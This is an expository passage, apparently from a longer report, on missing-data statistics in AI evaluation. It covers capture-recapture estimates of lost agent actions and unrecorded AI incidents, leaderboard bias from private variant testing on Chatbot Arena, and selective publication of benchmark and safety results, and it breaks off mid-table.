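In the fifth study, equipment failures caused the losses. Two programs replayed recorded sessions from two AI models, with about 330 actions per run. The first record of these actions was the programs' own activity logs, which passed through one relay. The second was the access logs of the servers they called, which passed through another. In the main test, both relays shut down together and restarted 15 to 45 seconds later. The third record was the system's final state, which misses the roughly 40% of actions that later ones overwrite or undo.

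Because the relays failed together, the main estimate treated the two logs as one list and the final state as the other. These are the combined counts for all 277 usable runs:

| | Visible in the final state | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one log | 46,294 | 30,323 |
| In neither log | 9,223 | 6,252 |

An analyst would not know the figure of 6,252, but the formula with θ = 1 estimates it as 30,323 × 9,223 / 46,294, or 6,041, which is 3% too low. The estimate is close because the final state showed nearly the same share of the actions that both logs had lost (59.6%) as of the others (60.4%). The two shares differed more within individual runs, but the median error per run was still only about 4 actions.

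The estimate from the two logs without the final state was 54 actions too low on average, and its 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. On average, one log missed 19% of actions and the other missed 30%. If the logs had failed independently, about 6% of actions would have been missing from both, but shared outages raised this to 17%. A second log therefore adds little if the same fault can stop both from recording.

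The capture-recapture estimate was closer to the true count than the number of gaps in the request numbers in 223 of the 277 runs, partly because it also used information from the final state. Chapman's formula with an ordinary interval was about as accurate as the main method, but its interval contained the true count in only 250 runs, compared with 269 for the main method. The main method allowed for differences between sessions, which made its intervals wider and so more likely to contain the true count.

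### The study's own missing runs

Coverage is the share of repeated trials in which an interval contains the true value. Theodoro planned 300 runs of the main test but excluded 23 for technical problems, so the study has missing data of its own:

| Treatment of the 23 excluded runs | Intervals containing the true count | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 269 of 277 | 97.1% |
| Count them all as failures | 269 of 300 | 89.7% |
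| Count them all as successes | 292 of 300 | 97.3% |
| Score the 20 with full records and count the other 3 as failures | 288 of 300 | 96.0% |

The second and third rows are worst-case bounds. The registered criterion required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for coverage to be at least 90%. Coverage meets this criterion if the excluded runs are left out, with a lower end of 94.4%, but not if they are counted as failures, which gives an interval of 85.7% to 92.6%. Theodoro had committed in advance to publishing both figures.

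The reasons for the exclusions suggest that the first figure isn't badly biased. Theodoro ran everything on a laptop, which sometimes went to sleep or ran low on battery. Across all versions of the test, 58 runs started after the battery read 11% and before someone plugged the laptop in. Theodoro excluded 17 of these for short delays, compared with 4 of the 359 runs at other times. Some of the 17 had no relay outage. If the laptop's power caused the exclusions, the excluded results may be close to missing completely at random (MCAR).

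The 20 excluded runs with full records are consistent with the main result, since the interval contained the true count in 19 of them. But Theodoro scored them only after seeing that result, and they did not meet the test's timing rules.

The rules also required Theodoro to drop any run in which a log file was empty or a relay delivered none of one program's access log. These exclusions could have been more harmful than the others, because such runs may have had the heaviest losses and dropping them could have made the results missing not at random (MNAR). None of the 23 runs failed for those reasons.

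The confidence interval for coverage also treats the runs as independent, although they reused the same recorded sessions. Theodoro couldn't estimate the effect of the reuse precisely enough to rule out true coverage below 90%.

The results come from one author's test rig, with a single outage in each two-minute run. Theodoro also chose the mix of tasks, which determined how much would be missing from the final state. A company with different software or longer outages would need to test the method on its own systems.

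### Failures that the output doesn't show

The simulated losses show how easily coverage can collapse. Every row describes an interval that should contain the true count 95% of the time:

| Simulated condition | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Entries lost one at a time, exact matching | 95% |
| Entries matched by what the action did, customer tickets | 89% |
| Entries matched by what the action did, infrastructure tickets | 40% |
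| Logs 10% more likely to lose actions that the final state hides | 65% |
| Logs 20% more likely to lose actions that the final state hides | 19% |
| Twelve consecutive actions lost together, customer tickets | 56% |
| Twelve consecutive actions lost together, infrastructure tickets | 80% |

Matching by effect fails when two different actions do the same thing. If an agent restarts a server twice, for example, one log may contain only the first restart and another only the second, and the analyst may count them as one action that both logs recorded. In the earlier two-list example, ten such false matches would raise the overlap from 40 to 50 and lower the estimate from 200 to 160. Missing ten real matches would lower the overlap to 30 and raise the estimate to 267.

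Exact identification numbers restored coverage to about 95% for both kinds of ticket, but they have to be on every record. The final-state comparison had none, and when only the trace and the gateway log carried them, coverage for infrastructure tickets reached just 86%. When 5% of the lines in all three records appeared twice, coverage fell to 9%.

Losses that depend on the kind of action break the independence assumption. If the logs are more likely to lose the actions that the final state hides, the three records tend to catch the same actions, and the estimate is too low. In a repeat of the 20% condition with different random losses, coverage was 25% and the average interval was 46 actions wide, compared with 39 under normal conditions. An analyst would see a slightly wider interval and have no reason to distrust it.

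When a log loses a block of entries, one fault causes many losses, but the ordinary interval is calculated as if they were separate events, so it is too narrow. Adjusting for differences between sessions, as in the live test, raised coverage to 95% for customer tickets and 99% for infrastructure tickets, and made the intervals 2.5 to 3 times as wide. The adjustment could not correct for losses that depended on conditions shared by all three records in a session. In one simulation of such losses, it raised coverage for customer tickets only from 43% to 50%.

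An analyst therefore has to check the logging equipment as well as the estimate. Two logs that share a power supply, a network connection or a relay may fail together, and a log of results may omit whole categories of action. If the analyst can't rule out dependence between the logs, reporting totals for several values of θ is safer than reporting only the total for θ = 1.

### What overlap could say about AI incidents

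Capture-recapture could in principle estimate how many AI incidents the public databases miss. The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* describes a proposal by political scientists Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan to use the method for underreported events. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI incidents.

The data needed to measure the overlap between incident databases are only partly ready. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) pooled 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. They didn't remove incidents that appeared in more than one, so the total doesn't show the overlap. A merged list like the one Allmendinger and colleagues built could show it if the list recorded which databases contained each incident.

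The estimate would probably be far too low because all three collections rely on news stories. Suppose that 100,000 incidents occur and 10,000 reach the news. One database records 1,000 of those 10,000 and another independently records 6,000, so about 600 appear in both. The two-list estimate is 1,000 × 6,000 / 600 = 10,000, which is the number of incidents in the news but only a tenth of all incidents. The other 90,000 had no chance of entering either database, so they don't affect the estimate.

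Even the estimate for incidents in the news would probably be too low, because both databases are more likely to include widely reported incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues note that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

Matching errors could instead raise the estimate. The databases define incidents differently, and the OECD monitor sometimes splits one event into several entries. If an analyst failed to match a quarter of the 600 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 10,000 to about 13,300. The higher figure would be closer to the true 100,000 only by accident, and better matching would lower it again.

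Adding a third news-based database would not solve the problem. Three lists give seven counts, which are enough to estimate the total and the dependence between each pair of lists only if no further dependence links all three, and a shared reliance on the news creates such a dependence.

A list from another kind of source would help more. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, for example, compares the AIID with California's mandatory crash reports, but these cover only self-driving cars. For other harms, analysts could try court filings, regulators' records or insurance claims, though a lawsuit can also lead to news coverage, which would increase the overlap between the lists.

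Zens and Sigman (2026) show what a fuller analysis might look like in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*. They studied 1,562 deadly incidents in a database of migrant deaths and sorted the sources for each incident into four lists: international organizations, governments, humanitarian groups and the media. Their model allows for dependence between the lists, changes over time and deadlier incidents being easier to detect. They estimate that between 2,170 and 2,952 incidents occurred, so the database contains 53% to 72% of them.

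Because the same team compiled all four lists, it might not have recorded a newspaper story about an incident it had already confirmed through the United Nations. The lists would then appear to overlap less than they really did, which could make the estimate too high. An AI incident database would have the same problem if its editors stopped looking for sources once they had enough to verify an incident.

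Until such data exist for AI, the number of recorded incidents, with duplicates and false entries removed, is a minimum for the true number. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses recorded incidents this way.

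## Leaderboard scores chosen from private tests

A developer can test many versions of an AI model and publish only the best score. That score will usually be too high even if every test was honest, because the highest of several imprecise measurements tends to be a lucky one. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of AI answers. Critics calculated that private testing could add about 100 points to a model's score there. The site's operators put the effect at about 11 points, but the two figures measure different things.

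### How votes become scores

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the voting works. A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The site chooses the models and hides their names until the visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The voters are volunteers whose tastes may differ from those of other users, but hiding the names stops them from judging a model by its reputation.

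A simple win rate would depend on which opponents a model happened to face. The site therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength βᵢ so that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

It finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to scores, with 400 / ln 10 (about 174) points for each unit of β. Ignoring ties, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their contests, and one with an 11-point lead should win 51.6%.

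### Twenty-seven unreleased models

Developers can also enter models they haven't released. LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, published rules for these entries in March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024). An unreleased model competed without its real name until its rating stabilized or the developer withdrew it. LMSYS then sent the result privately to the developer and removed the model. A developer could enter ten variants of a model, compare their scores and release the one that scored highest. The other nine scores would be missing not at random (MNAR), because the developer dropped those variants for scoring lower.

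Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this practice with data on 2 million contests and 243 public models. The site's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers also collected about 5,900 contests between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 64 private models from 10 organizations. Google had 10 of them, and Meta had 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers found another 16 Meta models on the site's separate vision leaderboard, for a total of 43.

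These counts are approximate because responses from another 14 private models never identified their developer, and those from some of the site's own experimental models named ChatGPT. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained by choosing among its variants. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer that tested 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second.

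Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. Arena, which has its own reputation to protect, replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for companies such as OpenAI and xAI. Cohere had entered some of the nine for the study.

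Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic groups and suspected that only some developers knew they could enter several variants. By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed all developers to do so.

### A simulation and a live test

To estimate the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants had scores drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200. For each number of variants from 1 to 50, they drew a set of scores 100 times and took the highest score each time. With ten variants, the highest score was about 100 points above the mean.

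They also ran a live test in March 2025, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena objected that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals for the identical copies' scores, which it gave as 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 with a margin of about 20. With margins that wide, two identical models would differ by at least 15 points about a third of the time, so the gap is consistent with chance, as Arena said. But a developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this chance variation. The best estimate of the copies' true score is about midway between the two results, so publishing only the higher one would have overstated it by about 8 points.

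The larger model's two versions probably did differ in quality. If their margins were similar, a gap of 38 points would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

### Where 100 and 11 come from

Arena also rejected the simulated gain of 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena's own simulation produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the dispute, explains that this simulation used identical submissions.

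The two results can be compared by working out the spread behind each. On average, the highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies a known number of standard deviations above the mean. This number is 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Dividing the gain by it gives the standard deviation of the scores:

| Estimate | Variants | Gain in points | Standard deviations above the mean | Implied standard deviation in points |
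|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 10 | 100 | 1.54 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 20 | 50 | 1.87 | 27 |
| Arena | 50 | 11 | 2.25 | 5 |

Increasing the number of variants from 10 to 50 raises the gain by less than half. The spread matters much more, and the main estimates of it differ by a factor of 13. The paper's appendix gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants. That implies a spread less than half as large as the one in the main text.

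Arena's spread of 5 points is close to what the randomness of votes alone would produce. According to the appendix, a score based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347 / √n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. This table shows how far the best of several identical variants would, on average, exceed their shared true score:

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
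|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 9 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 7.8 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the table gives 14 points, close to Arena's 11. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 for the same case because it uses the approximation √(2 ln N), which is too high when there are few variants. The two sides therefore nearly agree about the effect of chance.

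However, the effect would be larger with fewer votes. The identical copies in the live test had margins of error of about 20 and 27 points, compared with the roughly 12 points expected from 3,000 votes. With that much noise, the best of 50 identical variants would score about 27 points too high. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimated gains of 32 to 56 points from 27 variants, depending on how the votes were processed, but it used a sample of only 4,676 contests.

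As the paper describes it, the simulation draws each variant's true score from a distribution with a spread of 65 points and picks the highest, without simulating any votes. The 100 points therefore come entirely from assumed differences in quality, not from luck in the voting. The paper doesn't show that real variants differ that much. The 38-point gap in the live test would fit a standard deviation of about 34, including noise, but a single pair is weak evidence.

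### Luck and real differences

In practice, a winning variant is usually both better than the others and luckier. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, σ the standard error from voting, and c the number of standard deviations for the highest of N draws. If both the true scores and the errors are normally distributed, the winner's average lead over a typical variant is

measured lead = c × √(τ² + σ²).

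On average, a share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, this gives:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| 65 | 130.5 | 129.3 | 1.2 |

When the variants differ more, the measured lead is larger but the published score is less overstated, because a much better variant can win without luck. If the variants differ as much as they do in Singh and colleagues' main simulation, the published score is almost exactly right for the chosen model. Arena argues in its technical note that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

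Singh and colleagues also worried about fairness between developers. Suppose that company A tests 27 variants whose true scores average 1,200 points, with a standard deviation of 20, while company B tests only one model and its typical model has a true score of 1,230. A's chosen variant has an expected true score of about 1,238. Someone choosing between the two released models should therefore prefer A's, but would be wrong to conclude that A usually builds better models. B might have come first if it had tested as many variants.

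A real lead on Arena may also reflect little more than style. Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well there.

The real lead helps users only if the developer releases the variant it tested. Meta's highly ranked Llama 4 entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was adding the public version to the site. In the example with 27 variants and a standard deviation of 20, a company that tested the winner but released an average variant would overstate its product by 41.9 points, compared with 3.8 if it released the winner.

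### Why new votes remove the luck

A developer chooses the winning variant partly because its early votes were unusually favorable. Votes cast after that choice have no such bias, so a score based only on them is right on average. Calculating that score doesn't require knowing how many variants the developer tested or how much they differed.

If the site keeps the early votes in the score, the bias fades slowly. It shrinks roughly in proportion to the early votes' share of the total. Suppose that the best of 27 identical variants starts 12.7 points too high after 3,000 votes:

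| New votes | Overstatement if early votes count | Overstatement if only new votes count |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 35,000 | 1.0 | 0 |

Discarding the early votes makes the score less precise. With 2,000 new votes, the standard error would be about 7.8 points, compared with roughly 4.9 for all 5,000.

In its 2025 reply, Arena said the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. In this example, 60% of the bias would remain after those 2,000 votes if the early votes still counted.

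A fall in a model's score after release doesn't measure the bias exactly, because voters and their prompts also change.

### What the 2026 policy leaves unpublished

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site introduced a "preliminary" label for such scores in September 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on April 30, 2026, sets out the current rules:

| Issue | Policy |
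|---|---|
| Which models appear on the leaderboard | Only publicly available ones, including some in early release on Arena |
| Minimum number of votes | 1,000, though typically more |
| Models tested anonymously before release | Score stays "preliminary" until the model has "enough fresh votes" |
| How many fresh votes are enough | Not stated |
| Whether early votes stay in the final score | Not stated |
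| Whether the tested and released models are identical | Developer must confirm this in writing for an early release on Arena |
| How many variants the developer tested | No requirement to publish |
| Scores of unreleased variants | Arena shares them privately with the developer |

The label now applies no matter how many variants a developer tested, which is broader than Arena's original promise. But readers can't tell how much bias remains when the label disappears. At the minimum of 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would start about 22 points too high.

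Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it doesn't stop the test, and it publishes the result.

Arena can exclude early votes from a model's score. On July 12, 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, and the model had been on the leaderboards since June, so this wasn't necessarily a correction for private testing.

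Arena also uses a form of inverse probability weighting to correct for some models appearing in more contests than others, but this can't correct for unpublished variants because they have no leaderboard scores to weight.

### Publishing every result

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant it tests. Willison asked for a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores. In its first response to the criticism, which Willison quotes, Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. That rule stops developers from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but they can still use the scores to choose which model to release.

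Readers who could see every variant's score could estimate how much luck raised the best one, without waiting for new votes. Suppose ten variants average 1,200 points with a standard deviation of 12, and the best scores 1,220. If each score has a standard error of 6.3, noise accounts for about 40 of the total variance of 144, or 28%. Roughly 72% of the winner's 20-point lead over the average is then expected to be real, which puts its expected true score at about 1,214. This correction assumes normally distributed scores, and ten variants give only a rough estimate of the spread.

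The number of variants would be useful on its own. For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, the expected overstatement under the same assumptions is at most 12.7 points, which is the value when all the variants are identical. Readers could then be fairly confident in a lead of 60 points but not in one of 5.

Publishing every result would also let readers see how good a developer's typical variant is, which they can't learn from new votes on the winning variant. Developers might object to publishing results for products they haven't announced, and some might move their tests elsewhere.

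Singh and colleagues also suggest limiting each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time. At 3,000 votes, the best of three identical variants would score about 5 points too high, compared with 13 for the best of 27. But a developer could test nine batches of three and still choose from 27 scores. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover every variant tested before a release.

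The top score on the leaderboard would still be biased with a limit or full publication. Even if every developer entered just one model, the one in first place would probably have been somewhat lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that this bias also affects benchmarks with secret questions, because it comes from sampling noise. The paper proposes publishing adjusted scores beside the raw ones, along with each model's range of plausible ranks.

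## Gaps in tables of published benchmark scores

Developers choose which test results to publish, as well as which variant of a model to enter on a leaderboard. Comparisons of AI models often start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and most of the cells are empty. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 4,493 of the 59,408 cells, or 7.6%. They then merged near-duplicates and dropped models and benchmarks with few scores, leaving 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23.3% of the cells filled.

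### Why a cell is empty

The reason for a gap affects which scores are missing and how the published average misleads:

| Reason for the gap | Scores most likely to be missing | Average of the published scores |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark costs too much to run | Those of developers with small budgets | Too high if those developers have weaker models |
| The benchmark is newer than the model | Low scores of old models | Too high |
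| The benchmark has become too easy | High scores of new models | Too low |
| The developer disliked the result | Disappointing scores | Too high |

An analyst can allow for a benchmark's age, because release dates are public. If age is the only reason for the gaps, the scores are missing at random (MAR). If developers hold back disappointing results, the scores are missing not at random (MNAR).

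A benchmark table alone rarely shows why a score is missing. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, write "not reported" wherever they found no public score. They explain that the test may not apply to the model, or that the developer may not have run it, may have run it without disclosing the result, or may have left it out for strategic reasons.

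In one comparison, the Indian model Sarvam-105B has the best published score, 90.6%, on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. The developers of the strongest models no longer publish MMLU scores because so many models do well on it. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, Sarvam-105B scores about 15 points below the leader. Claude Opus 5 has the highest score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, but Anthropic published no score for it on three other programming benchmarks. A reader who looked only at those three columns might wrongly conclude that it is weak at programming.

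### Fitting one ability scale across the gaps

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared models that had taken different tests. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the cells. Their method gives each AI model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

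A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise with ability. Software finds the values that best fit the published scores. To anchor the scale, the researchers fix one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

The method corrects for developers who publish only their results on easy tests. Suppose two models both have an ability of 2, and two benchmarks, each with a slope of 2, have difficulties of 1 and 3. Each model should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If one developer publishes only the easy result and the other publishes both, the models' average scores are 88% and 50%, but their fitted abilities are the same.

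The fit doesn't correct for developers who publish only the results that beat expectations. It uses only filled cells, so it assumes that, after allowing for ability, difficulty and slope, a score's chance of publication doesn't depend on whether it is above or below the curve. The typical error in cross-validation was about 10 percentage points. If a developer hid every score below the curve and the errors were normally distributed, its published scores would be about 8 points too high on average. Near the middle of a benchmark with a slope of 2, that would raise the model's estimated ability by about 0.16 units. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so this is equivalent to three or four months of progress.

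Epoch AI, the research organization that collected the scores, runs five of the benchmarks itself. This reduces the problem, because developers can't withhold those results.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the empty cells. To test their method, they hid half of each model's published scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. This shows that the method can predict scores developers were willing to publish, but the test result would be the same even if the unpublished scores were typically 15 points below its predictions. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) has the same limit, because nobody has the true values for cells that were empty from the start.

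### Publicized and unpublicized benchmarks

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers train for particular benchmarks or report their scores selectively. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had ever published a score on it. They then estimated each model's ability twice, once from nine publicized benchmarks and once from ten others, all created in 2024 or later.

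Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the publicized benchmarks. The paper equates this with two months of progress, but at its main rate of 0.55 units a year it is about two and a half months. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups, using each of about 20 benchmarks in turn as the anchor. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, averaging 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant.

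The test could have missed a large effect. If chance differences are roughly normal, the average p-value implies a standard error, which in turn gives the size of effect that the test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. The answer depends on whether the test counted differences in both directions or only in favor of publicized benchmarks, which the paper doesn't specify:

| Type of test | Implied standard error | Effect detected 80% of the time | Equivalent progress |
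|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 0.10 | 0.27 | 6 months |
| One direction | 0.16 | 0.39 | 8 months |

The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, so an effect too small for the test to detect reliably could still reorder all of them.

The test cannot detect a boost shared equally by all models, however large. If every developer trained for the publicized benchmarks and gained the same amount, those benchmarks would appear easier in the fit and the estimated abilities would not change. The test also compares whole benchmarks rather than published and withheld scores. Anthropic's missing programming scores, for example, would count as gaps in the publicized group if any other major developer had published results on the same benchmarks. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employs two of its five authors.

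### Heckman's selection model

A selection model tries to estimate the effect of withheld scores directly. The economist James Heckman proposed the best-known version in 1979. Applied to benchmarks, it has one equation for the score and another for whether the developer publishes it:

score = f(x) + e

published if g(w) + u > 0

Here x stands for whatever predicts the score, such as the model's general ability, and w for whatever predicts publication. The error e is the amount by which the score beats expectations, and u covers unrecorded reasons to publish. Heckman assumed that e and u follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, the scores are MAR. If ρ is positive, developers tend to publish the scores that beat expectations, and

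average published score = f(x) + ρ × σ × λ,

where σ is the standard deviation of e, and λ is a number that grows as publication becomes less likely. Suppose that the true average is 70, σ is 10 points and ρ is 0.6:

| Chance of publication | λ | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.195 | 71.2 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 74.8 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 80.5 |

An analyst who sees only the published scores has to infer the true average from them. If every score has a 50% chance of publication, a published average of 74.8 is consistent with a true average of 70 and a ρ of 0.6, or with a true average of 74.8 and a ρ of 0. The analyst could tell these apart only by assuming that the errors are normally distributed, which may not be true.

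A factor that affects whether a score is published, but not the score itself, solves this problem. Suppose that papers publish 90% of their scores at conferences that allow long papers and 10% at conferences with a page limit, and that the published scores average 71.2 in the first group and 80.5 in the second. If the models are otherwise alike, both groups have the same true average, so selection must explain the 9.3-point difference. Dividing 9.3 by the difference in λ, 1.56, gives about 6 for ρ × σ. Subtracting 6 × 0.195 from 71.2 then gives the true average of 70.

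Ability can't play this role. Stronger models may be more likely to have published scores, but they also score higher, so the analyst can't separate the two effects.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much such a factor matters, using simulated data with ρ at 0.9. The table shows how often 90% intervals contained new values in the regions where data were least likely to survive:

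| Method | With a factor that affects only selection | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Heckman, equations fitted one after the other | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Heckman, equations fitted together | 89.1% | 84.7% |

The 84.7% is misleading because the predictions were still badly biased, and the intervals included the true values that often only because they were wide. Inverse probability weighting had coverage of 43.1%, worse than no correction, even though Howe used the exact probability of selection for each combination of recorded factors. Weighting can't correct for selection that depends on the unrecorded error.

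### The attempt on Papers with Code

In July 2026, Howe applied Heckman's model to published scores from Papers with Code, a site that collected results from machine-learning papers. For each type of task, Howe took the eight datasets with the most reported results and predicted each AI model's score from the dataset and that AI model's results on other datasets. Howe used the same information to predict whether a score was reported, so the analysis included no variable that affected only reporting.

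In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of +1 or −1, probably because the data contained too little information to estimate it. A true correlation of +1 or −1 would mean that the unrecorded reasons for reporting a score perfectly matched how far it was above or below expectations.

Even the sign of the correlation varied across the other fits. For a pair of image-recognition datasets it was +0.87, which suggests that researchers reported their better results. For machine translation it was −0.90, which suggests that they reported their worse ones. Researchers could produce a negative correlation by skipping easy tests for strong models, but a fit this unstable is poor evidence that they did. Howe presents the exercise as a caution, not as an estimate of selective reporting.

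Howe suggests that future studies might use page limits and dataset release dates. Release dates are a doubtful choice because the questions in an older dataset have had more time to leak into training data and raise scores.

### How often safety results are missing

Developers publish far fewer results on shared safety benchmarks than on capability benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* looked for published results for seven leading models on nine benchmarks of each kind. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results (57%), but only 5 of the 63 possible results on safety and responsible AI (8%). Worst-case bounds on the average safety score would therefore span 92 points on a 100-point scale.

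Developers may have run safety tests even where cells are blank. Stanford HAI notes that they run internal tests but rarely disclose the results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. Some may also have published results from other safety tests.

Counts also depend on what qualifies as safety information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found safety-specific fields in the documentation of 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. That count is based on keywords, so it can include documents that mention safety without giving a test result.

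*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers released with new models against 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on seven topics including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports covered these topics sparsely, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. In interviews, developers said they gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped win customers or the law required them. This suggests that many gaps come from a lack of incentive rather than a wish to hide bad results, though interviewees may be reluctant to admit to hiding them.

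Published safety results can also be selective. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns about developers who test for dangerous knowledge only with safeguards switched on. The model then looks less dangerous than it would be if someone got around the safeguards. Academic papers may instead make models look more dangerous than they are, since a successful attack is easier to publish than a failed one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore advises against treating either kind of source as an unbiased census.

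### Committing to a list of tests

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers register their tests before running them and keep the results that show no effect. A developer could do the same by publishing a list of benchmarks before testing a new model, so that readers would know which results were missing. If the developer listed 20 tests and published 17 with an average of 80%, readers could work out that the average for all 20 was between 68% and 83%.

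Some safety tests are too sensitive to name in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a question about whether developers used a cryptographic commitment. To make one, a developer publishes a code calculated from its list of tests, then reveals the list later to the public or an auditor. Anyone with the list can recalculate the code to check whether the list has changed.

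A commitment to report a fixed list of benchmarks has little value if the developer has already run the tests privately and listed only the ones that went well. The developer could also register several lists and reveal the most flattering, unless a public registry shows how many it submitted. A fixed list might also make scores less informative, because developers would know which tests to train for.

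An outside body could avoid these problems by choosing the tests itself and keeping some of them secret until training ends, but this fills the gaps only if it can publish what it finds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting of outside audits as inconsistent and cites analyses that found its quality had declined. Developers' reports often mention outside evaluators without explaining what those evaluators did. Outsiders also can't measure everything. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders covered bias and harmful content better than developers did, but only developers could give authoritative information about training data, costs and the working conditions of content moderators.

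If running every test costs too much, the outside body could pick a few at random for each new model and require the developer to publish those results. The random draw would affect whether a score is published but not the score itself, which is the kind of factor Heckman's model needs. Analysts could also compare the required scores with the voluntary ones, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty, to measure selective reporting without assuming that the errors are normally distributed.

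## Evaluation runs that end without a score

A published benchmark result can have gaps too, because some of the runs behind it may have ended without a score. Evaluators usually drop such a run, repeat it or count it as a failure. The usual treatment depends on how the run ended:

| How the run ends | Usual treatment | When this misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Count it as wrong | The test is meant to show what the model could do without its safeguards |
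| The run reaches a limit on time or tokens (units of text) | Count it as a failure | The limit was too tight for a model that was making progress |
| The connection fails | Repeat it | Long runs fail again and again, and the evaluator gives up on them |
| The software can't read the answer | Count it as wrong | The answer was right but in an unexpected format |

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks:

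| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 68 |
| Failed | 20 | 30 |
| Reached the time limit | 12 | 0 |
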